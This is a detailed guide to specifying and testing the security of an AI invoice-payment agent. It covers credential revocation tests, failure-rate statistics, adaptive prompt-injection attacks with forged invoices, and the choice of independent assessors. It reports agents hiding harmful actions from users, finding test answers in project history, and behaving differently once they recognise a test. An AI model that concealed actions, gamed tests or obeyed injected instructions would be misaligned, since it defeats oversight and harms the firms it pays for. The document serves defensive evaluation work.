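A testable requirement has five parts: a subject, a measurable condition, a test procedure, a pass mark and the evidence to keep. The agencies' advice to keep agents from writing to logs is a good example because it is nearly complete.

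The *subject* is the exact thing the requirement applies to. "The vendor's agent" is too vague, because the vendor might test a demonstration copy with different permissions. The manufacturer should write "invoice agent version 4.2, using the account it uses in our payment system". The *measurable condition* is what must be true of the subject, in this case that the account cannot change or delete any entry in the payment log.

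The *test procedure* describes what the tester does. In this example, the tester logs in with the agent's account and tries to edit one entry, delete another and switch off logging. Without an agreed procedure, the vendor could just look at the settings page and report that the permission is off. The *pass mark* is the result that counts as success. Here, all three attempts must fail and both entries must be unchanged afterwards.

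The *evidence* to keep is the log server's own record of the attempts, with copies of the two entries from before and after. The manufacturer should also decide in advance what happens if a record is missing. Otherwise, the vendor will argue that an incomplete test is a pass. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. A file of invoice tests could contain suppliers' real account numbers, so the requirement should state who may see it and how long the manufacturer keeps it.

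Official guidance usually supplies a rough version of the condition and leaves the other parts to the reader.

### From "temporary and revocable" to a pass or a fail

NIST's tenet that an agent's access should be temporary and revocable is harder to turn into a test, because it lacks numbers as well as a procedure. The reason for the tenet is clear. NIST warned in August that long-lived keys can end up in plain text in configuration files and logs, according to @IT's Japanese news report *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Anyone who finds such a key may be able to use it, so a stranger could schedule payments in the invoice agent's name.

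FedScoop's October commentary, *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, asks how long an agent's authority should last and how quickly someone can revoke it. A vendor could answer both questions badly and still meet the tenet's wording, because a key that expires after a year is temporary, and a key is revocable even if the vendor cancels it only on the next working day, after a phone call to its support desk.

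The manufacturer therefore has to choose two times. It can set the credential's lifetime by following the six agencies' advice that a credential should expire when the job is complete. If the longest run of invoices takes ten minutes, a lifetime of 15 minutes leaves some margin. A much shorter lifetime would interrupt ordinary work, while a much longer one would give a thief more time to use a stolen credential without benefiting the work.

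The revocation time should depend on how much money the manufacturer can afford to lose. Suppose the payment system accepts at most *r* payments a minute from the agent, each for at most *L* dollars. A thief with a working credential can schedule payments worth up to *r* × *L* × *t* dollars in *t* minutes. With two payments a minute and a limit of $5,000 each, that is $10,000 a minute, or $150,000 over the full 15 minutes. If revocation takes effect within 60 seconds, the thief can schedule at most another $10,000 after staff give the order. If that is too much, the manufacturer can revoke faster or lower the limit on payments, and lowering the limit may well be cheaper.

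These are worst cases, since staff may be able to cancel scheduled payments before the bank sends them. But the 60 seconds start only when somebody notices the theft, so fast revocation helps little if a firm checks its logs once a month.

Expiry and revocation need separate tests because they often work differently. Many tokens carry their own expiry time and a digital signature. The payment system can check both without contacting the server that issued the token, so the check is fast and still works if that server goes down. But a payment system that checks only these will accept a revoked token until it expires. To make revocation work within 60 seconds, the payment system has to check each request with the issuing server or fetch a list of revoked tokens at least once a minute.

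The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar failure in one scenario. After an attacker compromises one component of a customer-support agent, the agent keeps relying on stored permission decisions, so it continues to use sensitive functions that should require a fresh check each time.

Automatic renewal can also make a short credential lifetime ineffective. If an agent can get a new credential whenever the old one expires, so can anyone who steals its means of renewal. The requirement therefore has to cover renewal.

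| Part | Requirement for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Subject | The credentials that invoice agent version 4.2 uses for the manufacturer's payment system, mailbox and supplier records |
| Condition | Each credential stops working no later than 15 minutes after issue and no later than 60 seconds after security staff revoke it. After a revocation, the agent cannot get a new credential until a named person restores its access |
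| Test procedure | A tester presents valid, expired and revoked credentials to each system and then tries to renew a revoked one |
| Pass mark | Every system accepts the valid credential, no system accepts one after either time limit, and the renewal fails |
| Evidence | The issuing server's record of each issue, expiry and revocation, each system's log of every attempt and its response, the settings in force, and the tester's name |

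For the payment system, the test could run as follows.

1. Get a new credential and use it to draft a payment of one cent to an approved test account. The system has to accept it. If it doesn't, later rejections may only mean that the system is down.
2. Keep a copy of the credential, wait until just over 15 minutes after its issue, and try to draft another payment with it. The system has to reject the attempt.
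3. Get another new credential, start an ordinary run of invoices and revoke the credential two minutes later. From a separate computer, use a copy of it to open the list of drafted payments every five seconds. The last success has to come within 60 seconds of the revocation. Then try to draft a payment.
4. Ask the issuing server for a new credential in the agent's name. The server has to refuse.

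If the tester revoked the credential after 14 minutes in the third step, they could not tell whether the system had rejected it because of the revocation or because it had expired. Opening the list every five seconds measures the delay to within about five seconds, without reaching the limit of two payments a minute. The clocks on the two servers also have to agree, or the measured times will be unreliable.

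The test should be practical to run. Zuplo, a company that sells software for controlling agents' access, reports that it revoked an agent's token mid-run and that its software rejected the next request. That is a vendor's account of its own product, but the manufacturer can repeat the experiment in an afternoon. In its August post, NIST wrote that organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens that work only with their intended recipient. The manufacturer could test this too, by checking that the mailbox rejects the payment credential.

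Suppose the payment system and the mailbox pass, but the supplier records system keeps accepting a revoked credential for four minutes because it stores permissions for five minutes at a time. Under the requirement, the agent fails, and the vendor knows what to fix. If the manufacturer decides that four minutes is tolerable for records the agent can only read, it should write a separate limit for that system and give its reason, instead of recording the failure as a pass.

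Passing this test would still cover only part of ASI03, the OWASP item on identity and privilege abuse. An agent that obeys a forged invoice uses a valid credential, so limiting the credential's lifetime won't stop it. This test needs only a handful of repetitions because ordinary software does the checking. A test with forged invoices would need more.

### LatticeFlow's conversion of the OWASP list

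LatticeFlow, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, has tried to turn the whole OWASP list into testable requirements. Its catalogue, *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, contains 41 controls for the ten risks and links some of them to pass/fail evaluations. Most of these evaluations are for Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic service for running agents.

LatticeFlow attaches at least one evaluation to only 19 of the 41 controls, so the conversion is far from complete. All three controls for ASI05 (unexpected code execution) have one, but none of the four for ASI07 (insecure communication between agents) do. There are only 14 different evaluations because some are used for several controls. The check for human approval, for example, is used for five.

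The most convincing evaluation tests behaviour. For ASI01, an automated attacker holds a series of conversations with the agent and tries to draw it away from its intended use, with a different pattern of attack each time. A judge then reads each transcript and classifies the agent as hijacked or not. This description specifies the subject, the condition and the procedure, but a buyer would still need to know how many conversations the attacker holds and how many hijackings LatticeFlow tolerates.

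Several other evaluations examine the agent's configuration. One checks whether the agent's standing instructions require it to treat incoming text as untrusted. An invoice agent could have this instruction, pass the check, and still pay a forged invoice. Another checks whether the application defines a human approval step for every action that its operator has designated as high-risk. If the operator forgot to designate payments to new bank accounts, the agent could presumably pass without an approval step for them.

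One of LatticeFlow's evaluations checks whether the agent validates what its tools return. Claude Managed Agents always fail it because they offer no way to add such validation. LatticeFlow is right to record the failure, since it tells buyers about a real gap. But LatticeFlow also uses this evaluation as the only one for a control that bans functions which run text as code, and the failure doesn't show whether the developers used those functions. Whether an evaluation fits its control needs to be checked, just as whether a control fits its risk does in a vendor's mapping.

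LatticeFlow handles missing evidence better because its check on the agent's restricted environment returns an error rather than a pass when a customer hosts the agent and nobody outside can verify the isolation.

The catalogue requires much less for credentials than the worked example does. Under ASI03, LatticeFlow checks that the deployment keeps certain credentials in a secure store and "prefers" short-lived tokens, but it sets no maximum lifetime. A control under ASI10 covers both revocation and emergency shutdown, but it has no evaluation. An agent could therefore pass all of LatticeFlow's credential checks and keep its access for hours after somebody tried to revoke it.

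In the catalogue, LatticeFlow gives no numerical thresholds for passing and does not state who chose them. OWASP can't have supplied them, since its list has none. LatticeFlow presumably set them itself, which is reasonable for the company that wrote the evaluations. A buyer who receives a result from a tool like this should ask what the thresholds are, who set them, and whether the vendor under test had any influence over them. LatticeFlow's evaluations are still more informative than a table of ticks, because a vendor can fail them.

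### Ageing and box-ticking

One reasonable argument against writing requirements this precisely is that they go out of date. Singapore revised its framework after only four months, and general advice dates more slowly than a specific number. LatticeFlow's permanent failure will be wrong once Anthropic adds the missing feature. The manufacturer's 15 minutes are based on a job that takes ten, and a later version of the agent might take two minutes or several hours.

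Precise requirements also make it easy for vendors to satisfy only the wording. A vendor can cut a credential's lifetime to 15 minutes but let the agent renew it indefinitely, or add a sentence to the agent's instructions because a check looks for it. Some requirements can even make matters worse. "A clerk approves every payment" is easy to test, but according to @IT, NIST warns that people who constantly receive approval requests may start to grant them by reflex. A vendor that sends the clerk 300 requests a day would pass the test, and the forged invoice would probably get through. As an alternative, NIST suggests that people approve a "flight plan" for the agent in advance and software stops the agent from departing from it.

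However, nobody can fail a vague requirement. If one-year keys and 15-minute tokens both count as "temporary", learning that a vendor meets the requirement should not change the manufacturer's confidence in that vendor. A more precise requirement would probably reveal real differences. Zuplo cites a survey by Kiteworks, another vendor, in which 60% of organisations could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Vendors' surveys deserve some suspicion, but even if the true share is half that, many organisations would fail a test of revocation.

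Vague requirements also go out of date, but this is harder to notice. When the agent's jobs get longer, anyone can see that 15 minutes no longer suits them and propose another figure. A requirement for "appropriate access controls" would still seem adequate even if the controls used to meet it had become useless.

Precise requirements seem clearly worth the effort for the few failures that could cost the manufacturer most, but less obviously so for everything else. Converting all ten of NIST's tenets into strict tests would be expensive, and since current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, the result might include some tests that no product on the market can pass. General guidance is good enough for a first conversation about the rest.

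Careful wording can reduce both problems. A requirement that no system accepts a credential more than 60 seconds after it is revoked will still apply if the technology changes, whereas "uses OAuth 2.0" may not, because it names a current protocol. The first wording also allows other designs, such as an agent that holds no payment credential and passes its drafts to a separate program. Box-ticking gets harder if the tester varies the details, for instance by revoking the credential at a time the vendor doesn't know in advance.

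The manufacturer should also write down the reason for each number, such as the $10,000 it is prepared to lose after giving the order to revoke. Whoever reviews the requirement can then recalculate the time limit when the payment limit changes. The review should happen at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, and after any change to the agent's model, permissions or payment limits. The manufacturer should set the new numbers itself, because a vendor whose product takes four minutes to revoke a credential has a reason to propose a five-minute limit.

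## Testing whether an agent's controls work

Ordinary software enforces a credential's expiry, so the manufacturer can test it with a few attempts. Whether the invoice agent acts on a forged invoice depends on a language model, which may reject the same forgery nine times and accept it on the tenth. A test therefore has to estimate how often the agent fails and allow for criminals who keep changing the forgery until it works.

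### The test, step by step

The tester first defines what the system includes. For the invoice agent, this means the model and its version, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions in the payment system, the mailbox and supplier records that the agent reads, and the rules for human approval. The tester should record all of these before the first run and check after the last that none has changed, because a change partway through would mean that neither version of the system had been fully tested. The payment system should be a copy with dummy accounts and no connection to the bank. This isolation matters because agents can do harm during a test, as they did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October include confirming containment before agents resume work.

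The tester then writes down the claims to test, with a pass mark for each. Two are enough to begin with: the agent schedules no payment to an account that staff have not approved, whatever is written on an invoice, and it pays each genuine invoice once, in the right amount. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise outside evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, and to acknowledge what they leave out. Evaluators who change a test should document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the tester kept changing the test until the agent passed.

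The tester inspects the design and configuration before any runs because this takes little effort and can reveal a failure early. For example, if the agent's account can approve its own payments, the tester can report a failure within the hour. The tester should read the permissions from the payment system itself, since the vendor's description may be out of date, and check that the rules are loaded. It also helps to trace every route by which a stranger's text can reach the agent and every action that can move money, because the test attacks should focus on these routes and actions.

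The ordinary tasks should resemble a normal month's invoices, including duplicates, foreign currencies and a few genuine changes of bank details. The genuine changes matter because an agent that refused every invoice would resist every forgery. The report should therefore give the share of genuine invoices the agent handled correctly alongside the share of forgeries it resisted. For the adversarial tasks, the tester sends forged invoices and revises them based on how the agent reacts.

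An agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Participants managed this more than 8,000 times. The full logs would have shown what happened, but the researchers consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

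The tester can avoid much of this reading by starting from the payment system's records and tracing any payment that should not exist to the run that caused it. Software can then search the other logs for near misses and for runs in which the agent passed by cheating. NIST's AI centre built such a tool to search its own past tests. Where software does the scoring, the International Network recommends checking its scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

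The tester reports each failure with its severity, the number of attempts it took and the settings at the time. The manufacturer and the tester have to agree on a severity scale beforehand. The scale for the invoice agent could be quite simple.

| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical | The agent schedules a payment to a criminal's account |
| Serious | The agent drafts that payment for a clerk and describes the account as verified |
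| Moderate | The agent saves the false account number in its memory but pays nothing |
| Minor | The agent holds up a genuine invoice for no good reason |

A failure that the agent conceals should move up a level, because the staff would be unlikely to catch it.

Finally, the report lists the changes after which its results no longer apply. For this agent, these changes are a new model version, different instructions, an added tool, a wider permission, a new source of documents and a changed approval rule. The report should also have an expiry date, because a model provider may update the model without telling anyone.

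### The rule of three

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result, meaning the rate that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

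Doctors use this rule for complications that nobody has seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder mainly for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

| Runs | Upper bound with no failures | Possible failures in 10,000 tasks | Upper bound with one failure |
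|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 | 0.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.16% |

A hundred clean runs leave open a failure rate of up to 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000 tasks. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 clean runs (2,995 exactly, according to a worked example in the documentation for the Python library reliability). At two minutes a run, 3,000 runs would take 100 hours on one copy of the invoice agent, or ten hours on ten copies, so time is rarely a good excuse for doing fewer unless a person has to take part in every run.

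The vendor's signed statement, discussed earlier, reported no unapproved payment in 500 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. If the agent failed that often, a criminal who sent 100 forgeries of the kind tested would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one payment (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰). The true rate may well be much lower, but 500 attempts without a failure can't establish that.

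Common shortcuts make the bound look lower than it is. If a tester produces 500 forgeries from 25 templates and the agent's response depends mostly on the template, the test may have only 25 independent trials, which raises the bound to 12%. Small groups also need their own bound. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug-safety specialists applying the rule separately to patients of different ages. Similarly, if only 60 of the 500 invoices were scanned images, the agent could still fail on up to 5% of scanned invoices.

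A test with no recorded failures may have missed some. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a trial reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. If the tester's checks catch only half of the agent's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 100 runs with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

A vendor can also run the test several times and publish the best result. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, but about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten batches of 100. The tester should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them. If the vendor repairs a fault after a failure, the count for the repaired version starts from zero.

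### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three holds only if the test runs are like a random sample of the future tasks. This is a fair assumption for genuine invoices, because next month's will probably look much like last month's. It fails for forgeries, because a criminal looks for one that works rather than sending one at random. So 3,000 runs without a failure on known forgeries put no limit on how often the agent will obey an unknown one.

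The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which retested twelve published defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's safeguards. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of the twelve. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. For one defence, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

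The retesters assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work in each case, so their results are close to the worst case for 2025. Models have improved since then. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They succeeded against every model, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, with no sign of the attackers running out of ideas. The organisers keep repeating the competition with newer models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

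Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that by autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their November report for Google DeepMind, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, still concludes that prompt injection has not been solved. They gave automated attackers of different strengths a fixed number of attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The most robust model they tested was Google's own Gemini 4 Argon.

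| Attacker | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Three weaker models | 150 | 100% with each |
| The strongest model | 150 | 87% |
| The strongest model | 320 | 66% |

The first row shows how the rule of three can mislead. A tester who had only the weaker attackers would have seen no failures in 100 scenarios and might have reported an upper bound of 3%. Against the strongest attacker, the same model failed in 13% of the same scenarios, and in 34% when the attacker had roughly twice as many attempts. A test result can therefore go out of date because attackers get better tools, even if the agent hasn't changed, so the manufacturer should add the release of a much stronger model to its reasons for a retest.

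Other models did far worse. The next best resisted all 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models did so in 5% or fewer. Buyers of an invoice agent should find out which model the agent runs on.

There are two reasons not to read these figures as failure rates for finished products. First, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models. In a smaller comparison with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against an older Gemini model in only 6 of 80 scenarios, although it had just 25 attempts at each. Second, the attackers behind these figures were trying to trigger harmless actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading, which a model has less reason to refuse than an obvious crime. This is less reassuring for an invoice agent than for most, because a payment to a new bank account doesn't look like an obvious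 crime either.

Controls outside the model seem to hold up much better than those that rely on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 0.02% for this attacker, though a different attacker might still get through.

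A program can recognise an unapproved account number about as easily as a secret. If the payment system itself rejects payments to unapproved accounts, the manufacturer's most important claim no longer depends on the model's judgement. The tester should then look for losses that the rule would allow, such as an inflated invoice from an approved supplier or a clerk who approves a new account because the agent vouched for it.

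### What the gap means for self-assessment

The original tests of the twelve defences mostly used fixed collections of known attacks or generic automated attacks, and nothing in the retest suggests dishonesty. An independent tester using the same methods would have got the same reassuring results, so a buyer should ask how hard the tester tried before asking who the tester was.

A near-zero failure rate against known attacks is therefore worth very little in a vendor's self-assessment. Defences that gave almost no protection against a determined attacker passed the easy tests, so passing one hardly separates strong products from weak ones. The problem has probably grown since 2025. Kurakin and colleagues report that leading models now resist the older fixed collections of attacks almost completely, so a vendor could get a good score just by choosing a recent model, regardless of how well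 its own controls work.

We can't use the retest to estimate what share of vendors' claims would fail in the same way, because the twelve defences were mostly research projects and the people who picked them expected to break them.

A vendor could run the harder test itself. Nasr and colleagues point out that whoever proposes a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and urge authors to spend time attacking their own work. But a vendor has a motive to stop early, because each successful attack its engineers find delays the release, and customers can't see when the engineers stopped looking. An outside tester gains a reputation by finding failures, at least if its fee doesn't depend on the verdict.

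The vendor can make its own result more convincing by publishing its test method. The manufacturer would want to know which attacker the vendor used, how many attempts it allowed per scenario, whether the attacker knew how the defence worked, and when the test took place. It also matters which models the attacks first worked on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Attacks taken from tests of a weak model are therefore an easy test for a strong one.

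Even when a demanding test produces no successful attacks, testers only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*", as Nasr and colleagues put it. The report on the invoice agent should use similar wording and state how much effort went into the testing, and should not call the agent secure.

### Access for the tester

A tester who can only email invoices to the agent and watch for payments will miss failures. They may not notice that the agent saved a false account number for later, and they may blame the model for a payment that a badly set permission caused. The tester needs the exact version and settings the manufacturer will use, the standing instructions and rules, the logs of both the agent and the payment system, and permission to make thousands of attempts without the vendor blocking them. They probably don't need the model's internal workings, which the vendor usually can't provide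 because another company runs the model.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers the details of every defence in the system. A criminal can spend months learning what the tester is told on the first day, though vendors may object that a real criminal would have none of this information. Because attackers in their competition had a similar advantage, seeing the agent's conversation and knowing exactly which action to trigger, Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability and not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. A vendor that worries about its trade secrets can ask for a confidentiality agreement or have the tester work on its premises.

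Time is often the scarcest kind of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. SecureBio got four days and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the conditions that evaluators need, an independent evaluation often requires at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

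These evaluators were testing general-purpose models under a launch deadline. The manufacturer is buying one agent for one job and can refuse to sign until the tester has finished. It should still insist that the report include the number of days and attempts, because "no failures found" after four days is a weaker result than it would be after four weeks.

### Held-back test data

A test loses its value once the vendor has trained its filter on the questions, even by accident. An agent can also find the answers during the test. NIST describes coding agents that were supposed to repair software but found the finished repair in the project's history. Others had internet access and could look up solutions on websites that hosted the test. An invoice agent might find last year's correct payments in the ledger and copy them, so the tester should remove those records from the test copy.

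NIST has started to offer sequestered testing, in which neither the public nor the models' developers can see the test data. On 27 July 2026, it announced a voluntary programme called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, and other organisations submit datasets with a task for the models to perform on them. NIST runs the models, scores them all in the same way and publishes the results.

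AITE doesn't yet help anyone who is buying an agent. Its first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it tests models, not agents with a particular firm's tools and permissions. NIST will take on only a very limited number of new tests in the first phase, though a trade association could in principle offer it a set of forged invoices for a new test later. Even then, NIST warns in its *FAQs* that nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. It also says that its reports are not endorsements, so a vendor that advertises an AITE result as NIST's approval of its product would be misusing the result.

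The manufacturer can hold back data on a small scale by taking a few hundred old invoices, changing the names and account numbers, adding its own forgeries and keeping the collection away from the vendor. However, if the vendor hosts the agent, every test invoice passes through the vendor's servers, so each one may be secret only until its first use. The manufacturer should therefore set aside part of the collection for the retest and write new forgeries each time. When it reports failures, it can describe the weakness and share only a few examples, because a vendor that has them all may fix those cases and leave the weakness in place.

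### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may notice that it is in a test even if the data is kept secret. If it behaves better when it notices, the result will be too optimistic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its early 2026 report on tests of the model, includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was the test. The model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the previous version and 50% for guessing. Yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who searched the logs for remarks such as "this looks like a test" would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

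Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, examined early versions of the same model and found no serious misbehaviour. But the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, and Apollo decided that it could learn little without much more work. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked that nobody treat its testing as evidence for or against the model. A candid result like this is more useful than a pass that the tester doesn't believe in, though few buyers will ever receive one.

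Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment that raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. This changed their safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings could be right, since a model's written comments about a test are only a rough guide to whether it has recognised one.

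For the invoice agent, the practical remedy is to make the tests realistic. Altered copies of real invoices, arriving at the usual times among ordinary work, are much harder to spot than invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly $1,000. The tester can also use the institute's method of showing the agent's model pairs of records, one from the test and one from real work, and asking which is the test. If it picks correctly far more than half the time, the tester should make the test more realistic and note the problem in the report.

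### From the test to real invoices

Professional evaluators say that test results carry over poorly to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. The UK institute gave a similar warning about its own findings on Opus 4.6. It had spent three working days on a limited number of scenarios, and a test of this kind could miss a model that misbehaves very rarely or only under particular conditions.

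Official guidance doesn't fill this gap yet. The International Network asks evaluators to match real conditions as closely as is practical, but its guide doesn't cover agent testing, adversarial testing or how to interpret results, which the manufacturer needs most. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues.

Testing is still useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. The invoice agent is also easier to test than most, because its job is narrow and the manufacturer has years of real invoices to copy.

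The manufacturer can also check for itself whether the result holds for its own payments. Each month, it could draw 300 of the agent's payments at random and compare them with the purchase orders, the suppliers' confirmed bank details and the bank's own records. If all 300 are correct, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for that month's payments. The rule's main assumption holds here because the sample is drawn from the payments the manufacturer cares about.

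Such a sample will contain few or no forgeries, so it shows almost nothing about how the agent handles attacks. To test that, the manufacturer can send a few forgeries of its own through the live mailbox without telling the vendor or the clerks, after arranging with the bank to stop any payment to the accounts named in them. If the agent fails clearly more often on live work than it did in the test, the test probably used the wrong kind of invoice, and the tester should rebuild it from the live invoices the agent got wrong.

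## Choosing an independent assessor

The manufacturer can compare its own payments with the bank's records every month, but it probably employs nobody who could spend weeks trying to trick an invoice agent, so it will need outside help with that. The vendor may offer a favourable report from a testing firm that the vendor chose and paid. The report may well be accurate, but before relying on it, the manufacturer should ask what the testing firm would have lost by writing an unfavourable one, and whether the firm was skilled enough to find the agent's faults.

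### Who selects the assessor and who pays

A vendor that selects its own assessor can hire several and show customers only the best report. In the earlier worked example, an independent test passed 90% of the good vendors and 10% of the bad ones, so a pass raised the buyer's confidence from 50% to 90%. If each vendor can instead hire up to three honest assessors, whose verdicts are independent, and needs only one pass to show, about 99.9% of the good vendors will get one (1 − 0.1³), but so will about 27% of the bad ones (1 − 0.9³). A pass then raises the buyer's confidence from 50% to only 79%. With up to ten assessors, it raises it to only 61%.

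In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI companies choosing their evaluators to bond sellers before the 2008 financial crisis, who could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. In September, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

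A simpler option is for the manufacturer to choose and pay the tester itself. If the manufacturer controls the tester, the assessment counts as second-party in ISO/IEC's terms, but that hardly matters to a buyer who wants the truth. The main danger is a manager inside the firm who has already promised the board savings from the agent and so also wants it to pass. Someone other than that manager should hire the tester.

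A small firm might not be able to afford an independent assessor on its own. Its trade association could collect money from members, randomly assign a tester to each product and have a second tester repeat some of the work. Researchers have tried a similar arrangement with factories in India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment to test whether this arrangement distorted the audits (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants in the control group kept the arrangement. For plants in the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and independent agencies rechecked a random selection of their reports. In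 the second year, these auditors also received a bonus for accurate reporting.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Faulty instruments would not easily produce that pattern, because unintentional errors should fall on both sides of the limit. Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants a false report of compliance. The treatment plants also reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

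The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, because they did it better once their incentives changed. More training would probably have achieved little under the old system. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It supports the combination, but is weaker evidence for a reform that changes only who pays.

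Agent tests are harder to recheck than factory emissions. An inspector can return to a chimney, measure again and compare the reading with a legal limit. Someone who rechecks a test of the invoice agent needs the same version and settings, and should still expect a slightly different count because the model's output is partly random. One honest tester could find three failures in 200 forged invoices and another could find six. But if one finds none and the other finds 40, at least one of them made a serious mistake or used much easier forgeries. The manufacturer can make rechecks possible by requiring the tester to keep every test invoice and the settings for every run.

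### Scope and other business

A vendor that sets the scope can often secure a good result without influencing the verdict. For example, it could ask for a test with typed invoices only, and the tester could truthfully report no failures even if scanned invoices fool the agent every time. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, warns that customers might mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her warning applies equally to her own firm's reports.

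The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, has a similar concern about whole systems of assessment. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". They cite New York's law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. According to Jefferson Public Radio, CDT advises assessors to look at a company's incentives as well as its technology. At the invoice agent's vendor, an assessor might ask whether the sales department can overrule an engineer who wants to delay a release.

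The manufacturer should write the scope itself, let the tester add to it, and let the vendor comment without removing anything. The report should list what the tester left out.

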